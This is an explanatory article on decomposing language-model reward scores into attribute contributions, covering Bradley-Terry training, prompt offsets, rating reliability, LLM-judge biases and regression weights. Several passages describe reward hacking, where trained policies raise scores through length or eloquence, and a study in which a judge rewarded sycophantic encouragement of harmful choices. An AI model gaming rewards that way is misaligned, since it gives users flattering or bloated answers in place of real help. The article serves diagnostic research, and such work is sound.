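# Decomposing Language-Model Reward Scores into Attribute Contributions

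## What a reward score is and what it means to decompose it

A reward model is a language model that outputs a single number instead of text. Given a prompt and a response, it produces a reward score, which estimates how favourably people would judge the response. Developers use reward models mostly to fine-tune chat assistants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they adjust an assistant step by step so that its responses score higher. The score does not show whether a response did well because it was correct, polite or long. Researchers have therefore tried to divide the scores of trained reward models into contributions from attributes, which are nameable properties of the response such as correctness, verbosity and harmlessness.

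### How a reward model learns to score

Most reward models follow the procedure that OpenAI's researchers used for InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They started with a GPT-3 model already fine-tuned on good answers, removed the last layer, which converts the network's internal state into probabilities for the next word, and trained the network to output a single number. The replacement layer, called the reward head, is usually linear: it multiplies each number in the last hidden state (the network's internal summary of the prompt and response) by a learned coefficient and adds up the products. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses each. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine responses give 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response.

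The pairs enter training through the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The model sets the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ at

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of two points gives 88%. For a pair with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the choice that the person actually made:

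L = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ).

The loss is close to zero when the preferred response scores far higher, and it grows when the order is wrong. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, notes that this amounts to logistic regression on reward differences. A label records which response someone preferred but not why. Labels are also noisy, and the contractors who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

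In RLHF, the trained reward model scores responses from the policy, the assistant being trained, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the policy towards higher-scoring responses. A penalty keeps the policy's output probabilities near those of the model it started from. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler use, rejection sampling, in which a developer draws several responses to each prompt, ranks them by reward, and fine-tunes on the best. Both uses compare responses to the same prompt, whereas in data selection a developer scores a pool of responses to many different prompts and keeps the highest-scoring fraction. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) takes the top 30% as its main case.

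### Why scores from different prompts need not be comparable

The Bradley–Terry loss leaves part of the score undetermined. Let c(x) be any function of the prompt alone, a prompt offset, and let r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). Then

r′(x, y⁺) − r′(x, y⁻) = (r(x, y⁺) + c(x)) − (r(x, y⁻) + c(x))

= r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻).

The loss depends on the scores only through this difference, so r and r′ fit the preference data equally well, and training can produce either.

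The ambiguity is harmless for RLHF in principle. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows that two rewards that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt have the same optimal policy, if training uses the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The zero point is also a convention. The InstructGPT researchers shifted their scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero.

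Adding an offset to every score for one prompt can change which responses are selected across prompts. Suppose two responses to prompt A score 3 and 1, and two responses to prompt B score 2 and 0. A developer who keeps the better half of the pool keeps one response to each prompt. Adding 4 to prompt B's scores raises them to 6 and 4, so the developer now keeps both responses to B and neither response to A, even though the loss and the order within each prompt are unchanged.

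In practice, a reward model's average score varies a great deal from prompt to prompt. For six open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated that between 34% and 64% of the variance in score on HelpSteer2, a public set of rated responses, lay between prompts. Human ratings of the same responses had almost no between-prompt variance. Some of the variation in reward scores between prompts does track quality, although a pairwise loss does nothing to ensure this. On HelpSteer, an older set where human ratings do vary between prompts, the same researchers selected the top 30% of responses by score, then subtracted an estimate of the prompt's average from each score and selected the top 30% again. The mean helpfulness of the selected responses was lower the second time for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

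The indeterminacy arises because people usually compare responses to the same prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues for comparing responses across prompts as well, noting that the Bradley–Terry model allows it. The difference c(x) − c(x′) would then enter the loss, and training would constrain it. Regression on absolute ratings also constrains the offset, since a wrong offset moves the scores away from the ratings. For the common case of pairwise training within prompts, *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) concludes that a score has no clear meaning outside a comparison. An explanation of the score therefore has to specify whether it concerns differences among responses to one prompt, differences between prompts, or both.

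### Baseline, contributions and residual

The decomposition has the form of an ordinary linear regression. In words, a score equals a baseline, plus the sum of the attributes' contributions, plus a residual. In symbols:

r(x, y) = b + Σₖ wₖ (aₖ(x, y) − āₖ) + e(x, y).

Here aₖ(x, y) is the attribute label, the value that a person, a language model or a simple count assigns to the response on attribute k. Its average over the responses in the sample is āₖ. The attribute weight wₖ is the change in reward associated with a one-unit increase in attribute k when the other included attributes stay fixed. The product wₖ(aₖ − āₖ) is the attribute's contribution to this score. The analyst chooses the baseline b and the weights to minimize the sum of the squared residuals e(x, y).

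Suppose a reward model's scores average 0.5, and the fitted weights are 1.2 per rating point for correctness and 0.4 per hundred words for length. If a response is rated one point above average for correctness and is 200 words longer than average, correctness contributes 1.2 and length contributes 0.8, so its fitted score is 2.5. If the reward model gives it 2.9, the residual is 0.4. A response of average length would get no contribution from length, however large the weight. Contributions describe departures from the average response in the sample, so a different sample would change them.

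To account for prompt offsets, an analyst can give each prompt its own baseline bₓ and measure each attribute relative to its average over that prompt's responses. The baseline then includes any offset c(x), and the weights depend only on comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) used a regression of this kind on a small open reward model. The model's training data included Anthropic's collection of 160,800 pairs of responses, in which people had chosen the more helpful or more harmless of the two. GPT-4 Turbo marked each text for the presence or absence of 19 features, and the regression gave every pair its own baseline. The weight of harmlessness was 2.09, so harmless text scored 2.09 points above harmful text with the other features equal. If the scores are read on the Bradley–Terry scale, this gap corresponds to odds of about eight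 to one in favour of the harmless response. In an earlier version of the model, not yet trained on Anthropic's data, the weight was −0.85.

A weight is in the reward model's own units, which differ widely between models. In the experiments of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models' internals, the average score gap between paired responses was 4 to 10 points for one Skywork model, depending on the type of pair, and 0.02 to 0.10 points for ArmoRM. A weight of 0.05 would be negligible for the Skywork model and large for ArmoRM. Comparing weights between models requires a common scale, such as standard deviations of each model's scores.

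Explained variance, or R², measures how well the whole set of attributes reproduces the scores:

R² = 1 − (variance of the residuals) / (variance of the scores).

The share of variance explained is 0 if the attributes predict the scores no better than the average score does, and 1 if they reproduce every score exactly. *HelpSteer* (2023), which introduced the dataset of that name, reports a simple example with human ratings in place of reward scores. A regression of rated helpfulness on correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity accounted for 73.0% of the variance, leaving a residual of 27%.

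A large weight can occur with a small R² because the weight describes how the score responds to the attribute, whereas R² also depends on how much the attributes vary in the sample. If nearly every response in a sample is harmless, harmlessness explains almost none of the variation in score, even if the model would give a harmful response a much lower score.

The residual is the part of the score that the chosen attributes, their labels and the linear form together fail to capture. In a survey of people, much of it would be random error, but a reward model is a fixed function that gives the same text the same score, apart from rounding in the computation.

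### Explaining a model, its data, or a model with built-in attributes

Two other lines of research are easily confused with decomposing a finished model's scores. The first explains the choices people made in preference data and needs no reward model. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, trained a sparse autoencoder (a network that represents each input using a few features from a longer list) on the differences between paired responses, had a language model describe each feature in words, and estimated how each one shifted people's choices. On the public voting site LMArena, responses that refused the request had a win rate 31 percentage points lower. In Anthropic's data, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered the win rate by 14 points. Across seven datasets, the features achieved on average 67% of a black-box reward model's improvement over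 guessing. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) also explains preference data, but does so with a short list of written principles.

Explaining the preference data is not enough to explain the reward model, because training transmits preferences imperfectly. Revel and colleagues examined a reward model trained on Anthropic's dataset and found that in 26% of the dataset's pairs, it gave the higher score to the response people had rejected. Some of those labels were probably mistaken or ambiguous, so the model's scores may be more accurate than the labels in those cases. Either way, a list of what the annotators preferred would misdescribe what this model rewards.

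The second line of research builds the attributes into the model. ArmoRM, by Wang and colleagues, has 19 outputs, trained by regression on ratings, for objectives such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second network takes the prompt as input and produces non-negative coefficients that sum to one. The final score is the weighted sum of the outputs, after a correction that removes their correlation with verbosity. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on the benchmark RewardBench, against 83.6 for a conventional Bradley–Terry model of the same size, so the added structure did not reduce accuracy there. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a later, related model that uses learned features instead of predefined objectives.

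In a model like ArmoRM, the weighted sum reproduces the score exactly. But each output is the prediction of a large network, and, as Jiang and colleagues object, a high correctness output does not reveal why the network made it high. An output labelled "correctness" may respond partly to confident phrasing. The design also does not help a developer who already has a conventional model and wants to know what it rewards. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between interpretable design and post-hoc interpretation, and note that conventional reward models still typically output only a scalar.

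### What the decomposition is for

In practice, people decompose a score to learn what a reward model rewards before they train a policy against it. Reinforcement learning raises the score in any available way, including ways the developers never meant to reward. This results in reward hacking, where responses score highly but people do not prefer them. Length is the standard example. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) reports that people's preference for longer, well-structured responses can mislead a reward model into giving these features too much weight relative to content. To counter this, the developers of the ChatGLM assistant balanced the lengths of responses in the training data.

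Wang and colleagues imagine a score that is due 40% to helpfulness and 60% to length. A developer who saw that breakdown could correct the reward model before training the policy. Real contributions seldom convert to such percentages because they can have opposite signs. If two contributions are +2 and −1, the total is 1, and the first contribution is 200% of it. The weights are still informative. In the model that Revel and colleagues studied, training on Anthropic's data lowered the weight of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. If the remaining weight reflects a causal effect, which the regression alone cannot establish, a policy could still gain reward from that model by sounding more eloquent.

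How far a developer can rely on such a reading depends on how much of the variation in score the attributes explain, what is left in the residual, and whether the weights are the ones the developer intended. Weights that match the intended preferences offer little reassurance if most of the score comes from something the attributes do not measure.

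## Attributes and how their values are obtained

A regression of reward on attributes needs a value for every attribute of every response. Analysts obtain these values from human raters, language models that label text, programs that measure surface features, or algorithms that discover attributes in the data. Each source has its own typical errors, which carry over into the decomposition.

### Human ratings

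The chip company Nvidia has released two datasets in which people rated responses on five attributes. For the first, *HelpSteer*, about 200 contractors in the United States rated 37,120 responses, with up to four responses to each prompt. One person rated each response, on its own, giving each attribute a whole number from 0 to 4. The guidelines told the raters to judge:

- helpfulness: how useful the response is overall;
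- correctness: whether it is free of factual mistakes and covers everything the prompt asked for;
- coherence: whether it is clear, consistent with itself and free of repetition;
- complexity: whether its language suits a child, a specialist or someone in between;
- verbosity: whether it is terse or wordy, given what the prompt called for.

These definitions sometimes depart from the everyday meaning of the words. Coherence does not require a response to do what the user asked. In one example from the guidelines, the user requests a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light, and a response that merely copies the passage's first sentence gets 0 for helpfulness and 1 for correctness, but 4 for coherence. Verbosity is relative to the prompt, so two responses of equal length can receive different ratings. For a yes-or-no question, a bare "yes" is succinct, whereas a reply that restates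 the question and explains the answer is verbose. The paper describes complexity as intellectual depth, but the guidelines base it on vocabulary and sentence structure, so a weight on this attribute mostly concerns wording.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) kept the attributes and the scale but collected more ratings per response. At least three people rated each response, and two more rated it if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. About 1,000 people took part. The dataset has 21,362 responses, two for each of 10,681 prompts, and they come from a wider range of models than those in the first dataset did. Each rater scored the two responses to a prompt one after the other, which helps keep the two sets of ratings on the same scale.

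| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Mean (standard deviation), HelpSteer2 | Agreement between raters, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1 | 1 | 2.87 (1.27) | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 2.96 (1.27) | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 3.64 (0.65) | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 1.70 (0.70) | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 2.00 (0.76) | 0.55 |

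In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness are nearly the same variable. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise in correlation between the two to the stronger models that wrote the responses. Nearly every response was coherent, so factual accuracy mattered more to the overall rating. Averaging several raters' scores and discarding outliers may also have contributed. Verbosity's correlation with helpfulness fell almost to zero, so a reward model that favours wordy responses would depart from these raters' judgements of helpfulness.

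### Reliability and the halo effect

The last column of the table gives Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. This version weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a four-point gap counts sixteen times as much as a one-point gap. The figures describe the dataset after the Nvidia team and its contractor had excluded about half of the annotations. In the first round of collection, kappa was 0.47 for helpfulness and 0.17 for coherence. The team and contractor then clarified the guidelines, removed raters who often disagreed with others, kept the three closest ratings for each response, and dropped about 10% of the samples because the raters still disagreed.

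Selection of this kind raises agreement by itself. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) released direct comparisons of the same response pairs, which raters made by choosing one of six options from "much better" to "much worse". Kappa rose from 0.49 to 0.84 when they kept only the three most similar judgements for each pair and discarded pairs where even those three were far apart. An analyst who asks ordinary raters to label new responses should expect agreement closer to 0.49.

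A related quantity, reliability, is the share of the variance in a set of ratings that reflects real differences between responses instead of rater error:

reliability = (variance of true values) / (variance of true values + variance of errors).

Averaging over several raters cancels some of the error. If one rater's reliability is R₁ and the raters' errors are independent, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of k raters:

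Rₖ = k R₁ / (1 + (k − 1) R₁).

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated the reliability of a three-rater mean for helpfulness in HelpSteer2 at 0.71 to 0.76, depending on the part of the dataset. Their overall figure for the training data, 0.73, corresponds to a single-rater reliability of 0.48. Other methods gave higher single-rater values of 0.62, when they compared one annotator with the others, and 0.78, among the three annotators kept for each response. The released rating is the rounded mean of the three closest annotations, so none of these estimates describes it exactly. HelpSteer has only one rater per response, so they could not estimate reliability from disagreement between raters and used values from elsewhere.

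A reliability of 0.73 means that 27% of the variance is error. Given the table's standard deviation of 1.27, the typical error in a helpfulness rating would be about two-thirds of a point on the five-level scale. Random error of this size limits how well any attribute can account for a reward score and distorts the fitted weights.

Adding more raters does not remove errors that the raters share. One such error is the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of a response affects each separate rating. Someone who likes a response may rate it as more correct and more coherent than if they had judged only those properties. The halo effect could have influenced the ratings in both Nvidia datasets, because the same person rated all five attributes of a response.

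The HelpSteer2 figures contain indirect evidence that ratings of correctness and helpfulness share errors. If the errors were independent, the correlation between the ratings could not exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If correctness is as reliable as helpfulness, which their equal kappas make plausible, that limit is about 0.73. Even if each rater has the highest estimated reliability, 0.78, the mean of three ratings has a reliability of 0.91, which is then also the limit. The observed correlation is 0.94, so the errors are probably positively correlated. A halo would have this effect, but so would an ordinary mistake. A rater who overlooks a false statement will rate the response too high for correctness and, as a result, for helpfulness. Assigning the two attributes to different raters would remove both sources of shared error. Verbosity and complexity are less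 exposed to a halo because neither end of their scales is better, so a favourable impression gives the rater no reason to move the rating up or down.

### Labels from a language model

An LLM judge, a language model prompted to rate or compare responses, can label far more text than a team of human raters. Revel and colleagues used one to obtain values for the 19 features in their regression. Movva and colleagues had GPT-5 mini compare 10,000 pairs of responses from each of five datasets on twelve features, such as an informal tone or a flippant joke. For each feature, the judge returned +1 if the first response showed more of it, −1 if the second did, and 0 if the feature was irrelevant to both.

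LLM judges tend to err in the same direction from one response to the next, for example by bunching their ratings at the top of the scale. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski asked three open models to rate the helpfulness of HelpSteer2 responses from 1 to 5. The most probable rating was 5 for 55% of the responses with Qwen3-8B, 69% with Llama-3.1-70B and 77% with Llama-3.1-8B. A label that is the same for most responses cannot explain differences in their rewards. They obtained finer-grained scores by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. For two closed models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, they instead averaged ten sampled ratings, which still left 27% and 36% of the response pairs tied, respectively.

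The order in which a judge sees the responses can also systematically bias its labels. Human raters show a slight position bias. In comparisons that Wang and colleagues collected, people preferred the second response in 41.6% of cases and the first in 36.5%, although stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The same researchers cite position biases of 25% to 75% in 2023 tests of GPT-4 and Claude as judges. An analyst can present each pair in both orders and average the two labels, which cancels a constant preference for one position.

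Sampling the same judge repeatedly reduces random variation but not systematic errors. The only way to check for these is to compare the judge's labels with human ratings on a sample. *HelpSteer* used human raters in 2023, when other datasets were already using GPT-4, partly because such checks were lacking. The check matters more when the judge and the reward model learned from similar data, because both may then mistake confident phrasing for correctness. A regression would then attribute to correctness some of the reward that is due to confident phrasing.

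### Computed surface features

Programs can count characters, headings, bullet points or bold phrases without errors of judgement. They can also approximate attributes that people would otherwise rate. To compare the outputs of trained assistants, *HelpSteer* measured verbosity by character count and complexity by the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which uses sentence and word length to estimate the school grade a text suits. It measured coherence by perplexity, which reflects how poorly a language model predicts each successive word.

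Computed measures typically err by precisely measuring the wrong thing. Character count ignores the prompt, whereas the raters' definition of verbosity depends on it. The Flesch–Kincaid formula ignores meaning, so a long sentence of nonsense scores as advanced. *HelpSteer* trained an assistant whose complexity and verbosity users could adjust. Raising verbosity increased the average response from 422 to 1,125 characters, but raising complexity increased the grade level only from 8.5 to 9.1. This small increase could mean that the assistant's language hardly changed or that the formula is a poor measure of the change.

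Another problem with perplexity is that its value depends on the model that computes it. The team first tried GPT-2-medium, found values above 100 for many responses, and switched to Llama 2 13B. They justified the choice by testing whether each model could tell a text from a shuffled version of it. On Reddit posts, Llama 2 succeeded 98.5% of the time and GPT-2-medium 88.9%. This test shows that perplexity responds to the order of a text, but not that it detects repetition, which the rating guidelines treat as a fault of coherence but which is easy for language models to predict.

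Computed features work best when the count itself is the attribute of interest. If a developer wants to know whether a reward model favours long responses, the word count is the right label, and a human rating of verbosity would only add noise.

### Attributes discovered from data

The three sources described so far require the analyst to choose the attributes in advance, so they do not measure any the analyst leaves out. Movva and colleagues instead extract attributes automatically from paired responses, in four steps.

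1. A text-embedding model converts each response into a list of 1,536 numbers that summarizes its meaning. Subtracting the list for response B from the list for response A gives a vector d that represents how the two responses differ.
2. A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct d from 32 feature values, z₁ to z₃₂, of which about four are non-zero for a typical pair. A positive value means that A has more of the feature, and a negative value means that B has more.
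3. GPT-5 reads five pairs with large values of a feature and proposes a short description, such as "uses emojis". GPT-5 mini then applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers correlate its labels with the feature's values. They repeat this for five candidate descriptions, choose the best one, and discard the feature if the correlation is not statistically significant.
4. A logistic regression estimates how each feature relates to people's choices: P(A preferred) = σ(α + βⱼzⱼ + γℓ), where ℓ is the difference in word count. The coefficient βⱼ therefore compares responses of equal length. Without this control, features that mostly track length appear among the preferences.

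The researchers trained a separate autoencoder on each of seven datasets: LMArena, Community Alignment, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, PRISM, Reddit comments, PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 mixture. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features received a description that passed the test in step 3. When they replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data, only 4.9 did. Allowing up to 128 features produced more near-duplicates and did not improve the prediction of choices.

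To measure how much of people's choices the features capture, the researchers used AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random pair in which people chose A above a random pair in which they chose B. Guessing gives 0.5. The features averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a conventional reward model with 3 billion parameters trained on the same data. The features recovered 93% of the reward model's gain over guessing on LMArena, 77% on PRISM, 70% on Community Alignment, 65% on Reddit and 30% on HH-RLHF. The paper reports the mean of these five percentages, 67%. A classifier using all 1,536 embedding numbers recovered 77%, so most of the shortfall comes from the embeddings lacking information that the reward model uses, and less from reducing them to a few features.

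Correctness is probably part of what the embeddings lack. Movva and colleagues expected text embeddings to encode it poorly, and they removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, before the analysis. The method is therefore unlikely to discover correctness, the attribute that tracks helpfulness most closely in Nvidia's ratings.

The typical error with discovered attributes is a name that does not match what the feature measures. Across all features, the correlation between feature values and labels based on the descriptions averaged 0.33, so a short name leaves out much of what activates a feature. An accurate description can also suggest the wrong reason for an effect. In Community Alignment, emphasizing environmental sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 percentage points. The examples suggest that raters disliked irrelevance.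 One user asked for outfits for a formal event and got advice on renting clothes to protect the environment. The raters were not hostile to the subject itself, since 75% placed themselves at the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on this data might penalize sustainability even when a user asks about it.

Annotators' explanations partly support the features. Some annotators of Community Alignment wrote down why they chose a response, and the method did not use these notes. According to an LLM judge, 60% of the notes mentioned at least one of the four features active for that pair, compared with 33% for four inactive features picked at random.

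The outcome in step 4 is a person's choice, so the 67% figure is not the share of a reward model's score that the features explain. However, the first three steps use only the responses, so the same features could serve as attributes for a reward model. The analyst would replace the person's choice in step 4 with the difference between the two responses' reward scores and fit a linear regression.

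### What makes an attribute usable

An attribute helps explain a reward score only if a rater can judge it without first deciding how good the response is. Verbosity meets this condition, and so does coherence as Nvidia defines it, since the copied sentence about blue light was perfectly coherent but useless. Correctness meets it less well because the guidelines define it to include completing the task, which brings it close to overall quality. An analyst could split correctness into narrower questions, such as whether the response contains a false statement and whether it omits something the user requested. Nvidia's annotation form for HelpSteer2 already has a checkbox for each.

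The attribute also has to vary in the sample. In HelpSteer2, coherence averages 3.64 out of 4, so there are few incoherent responses to show how a reward model treats incoherence. Low variation also reduces reliability, because the same amount of rater error makes up a larger share of the total variance. Which attributes vary depends largely on how the responses were generated. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instructions, but PRISM drew its responses from 21 models, whereas Community Alignment had one model write four responses with diverse values. Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's responses differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer, while Community Alignment's differ mainly in content. A decomposition based on Community Alignment could therefore show little about how a reward model treats refusals.

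Finally, the attribute must not be another name for the reward. Helpfulness comes close to being one. The HelpSteer2 guidelines describe it as an "overall quality rating", and in the comparisons collected by Wang and colleagues, the difference between two responses' helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of the preference between them. Reward models learn to predict such preferences, so a regression showing that their scores rise with helpfulness confirms that training worked but does not show which properties of a response earn the reward. The circularity is greatest for reward models trained directly on helpfulness ratings, as some of Nvidia's were.

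Including helpfulness also changes what the other weights mean. Suppose a model's reward equals rated helpfulness, and helpfulness rises by 0.9 points, on average, for each point of correctness. A regression on correctness alone gives correctness a weight of 0.9. If the analyst adds helpfulness, its weight is 1 and the weight of correctness falls to 0, because correctness has no association with reward once helpfulness is fixed. A reader could wrongly conclude that the model ignores correctness.

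This same property makes helpfulness useful for the narrower task of checking for a length bias. With helpfulness in the regression, a positive weight on length means that the model scores longer responses higher than equally helpful short ones. The check is imperfect because the ratings are coarse. Wang and colleagues found that when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. An apparent length bias could therefore partly reflect real differences in quality that the five-point scale doesn't capture.

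## Attribute weights: regressing the score on attributes

An analyst who has a reward score and attribute labels for every response can estimate the attribute weights by least squares. The meaning of a weight depends on whether the regression pools all the responses, compares only responses to the same prompt, or uses the differences between paired responses.

### Pooled regression

A pooled regression fits one baseline and one set of weights to all responses, regardless of prompt. A weight can therefore reflect differences between responses to different prompts.

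Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, fitted regressions of this kind to 15,636 responses from 11 chat models that they were training with reinforcement learning. An LLM judge set the rewards by predicting, on a scale from 1 to 10, how satisfied a simulated user would be. The users in this analysis all wanted encouragement, such as support for starting to drink or confirmation of their political views. The researchers treated this encouragement as harm, and a second judge rated how much of it each response gave. That rating was one attribute in the regressions, and the others were computed features such as the frequency of cautious phrases. Because responses from the same model tend to resemble one another, the researchers estimated the uncertainty of the weights by resampling whole models instead of single responses.

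Pooling becomes a problem when scores contain prompt offsets. In an invented example, prompt A is a factual question with responses of 100 and 200 words, which score 5 and 4. Prompt B asks for an essay and has responses of 500 and 600 words, which score 9 and 8. For each prompt, the longer response scores one point less. A pooled regression still gives length a weight of +0.88 per hundred words, because the responses to prompt B are both longer and higher-scoring. If the higher scores for prompt B come from an offset, this weight does not reflect how the model treats length. Offsets unrelated to the attributes do less damage because they add noise to the regression without biasing the weights.

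### A separate baseline for each prompt

To remove the offsets, the analyst gives every prompt its own baseline, or intercept:

r(x, y) = bₓ + Σₖ wₖ aₖ(x, y) + e(x, y).

This gives the same weights as subtracting each prompt's average from its scores and attribute labels and then running a pooled regression on what remains. In the example, the weight of length becomes −1 per hundred words. An attribute that is constant within every prompt, such as the subject of the question, drops out of the regression. Only prompts whose responses differ on an attribute provide direct evidence about its weight.

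*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) applied this method to human ratings. In the PRISM dataset, up to four models answered the same opening prompt, and the participant who wrote the prompt rated each answer from 1 to 100. The researchers computed 12 features of each of 29,347 responses and subtracted each conversation's average, which also removes differences between generous and strict raters. In a survey before the rating, participants said how much they cared about attributes such as factuality and creativity. Length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey did not ask about, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text features designed to match the surveyed attributes.

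Prompt baselines also discard real differences in quality. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate that 26% of the variation in rated helpfulness in HelpSteer's validation set lies between prompts. A regression with prompt baselines ignores that part of the variation, which matters to a developer who selects data across prompts. Such a developer can instead estimate two weights for each attribute, one for the prompt's average and one for the response's deviation from it:

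r(x, y) = b + Σₖ uₖ āₖ(x) + Σₖ wₖ (aₖ(x, y) − āₖ(x)) + e(x, y),

where āₖ(x) is the average of attribute k over the responses to prompt x. The weights wₖ are the same as with prompt baselines. The weights uₖ describe how average scores differ between prompts, and they can still contain offsets. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski use a related check: they regress a response's score on its own rating and on the rating of another response to the same prompt. A positive weight on the other response's rating means that the score is associated with something the two responses share.

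### Differences within pairs

When responses come in pairs, the analyst can regress the difference in score on the differences in the attributes:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = Σₖ wₖ (aₖ(x, y₁) − aₖ(x, y₂)) + error.

Subtracting the scores of two responses to the same prompt cancels the prompt's baseline. With exactly two responses per prompt, regressing the score differences on the attribute differences without a constant term gives the same weights as fitting a separate baseline for each prompt.

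If only the choice between the two responses is available, as with most human preference data, the analyst fits a logistic regression:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( Σₖ λₖ (aₖ(x, y₁) − aₖ(x, y₂)) ).

The coefficient λₖ is the change in the log-odds of winning for each additional unit of attribute k, so a coefficient of 0.5 multiplies the odds by e^0.5, or about 1.65. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023) fits this equation to human choices, using attribute scores from a prompted language model. The result is a Bradley–Terry model whose reward is a weighted sum of attributes. It explains people's choices and can serve as a new reward model, but it does not explain an existing one. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) applies a multi-option version of the equation to a language model's choices among items such as names and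 numbers. Its features include whether an item came first in the list and whether it starts with a vowel.

When a reward model's scores are available, the linear regression is usually the better choice, because the logistic regression counts a win by 0.01 points the same as a win by 5. The logistic coefficients also depend on how well the attributes predict the winner. If the attributes predicted every winner correctly, the best-fitting coefficients would be infinite, because larger coefficients would always bring the predicted probabilities closer to 0 or 1. A high λ can therefore reflect a small unexplained part of the score instead of a strong effect on it.

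### Standardized weights

Raw weights are in each reward model's own units, so an analyst cannot compare them directly between models. To put them on a common scale, the analyst subtracts the mean from each variable and divides by its standard deviation. The standardized weight is then

βₖ = wₖ × (standard deviation of aₖ) / (standard deviation of r),

which is the change in reward, in standard deviations, for an increase of one standard deviation in the attribute.

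Eshuijs and colleagues standardized their variables because the spread of rewards differed among their three settings. The standard deviation was 0.84 points for advice about risky behaviour, 0.91 for therapy conversations and 2.73 for political questions. A one-point difference was therefore 1.2 standard deviations in the advice setting and less than 0.4 in the political one. After standardization, harm had the largest weight for advice and political questions. In therapy conversations, cautious phrases had a negative weight, larger in magnitude than the weight for harm.

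One weight had an unexpected sign. For political questions, contrasting words such as "however" were associated with higher rewards, although the simulated users wanted agreement. Many responses mentioned the opposing view first and then explained why the user was right, so the positive weight did not show that the judge rewarded balance.

A standardized weight depends on the sample as well as the reward model. If a set of responses varies little in length, the standardized weight of length will be small even if each extra word has a large effect. For this reason, Eshuijs and colleagues do not conclude that the judge rewarded harm less in therapy conversations, where the chat models may simply have written safer responses. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing*, a paper on human raters, argues for raw weights instead, because a raw weight gives the expected change in the rating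 per unit of an attribute and stays the same when the correlations among attributes change. This holds if the ratings are a weighted sum and the regression includes every attribute that matters.

Raw weights are suitable for comparing one reward model across different samples, since the units of its scores stay the same. For comparing different reward models on the same responses, standardized weights are suitable.

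In a regression with prompt baselines, the standard deviations should be computed within prompts. Otherwise, a model with large offsets will appear to give every attribute little weight. If 64% of the variance in score lies between prompts, the within-prompt standard deviation is only 0.6 times the overall one, so dividing by the overall one would make each standardized weight 40% too small. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem for their features by dividing each one by its standard deviation within conversations. They leave the ratings in points, since all participants used the same scale.

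### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. An analyst has reward scores for a set of responses, together with ratings of helpfulness and verbosity. All three variables have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlations are:

- reward and helpfulness: 0.6;
- reward and verbosity: 0.5;
- helpfulness and verbosity: 0.5.

The model is r = β_H H + β_V V + e, where H is helpfulness and V is verbosity. Least squares makes the residual uncorrelated with both attributes. The correlation between reward and helpfulness must then equal the weight of helpfulness plus the weight of verbosity times the correlation between the two attributes. The same holds for verbosity, which gives two equations:

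β_H + 0.5 β_V = 0.6

0.5 β_H + β_V = 0.5.

From the second equation, β_V = 0.5 − 0.5 β_H. Substituting this into the first gives 0.75 β_H = 0.35, so

β_H = 0.35 / 0.75 = 0.467

β_V = 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.467 = 0.267.

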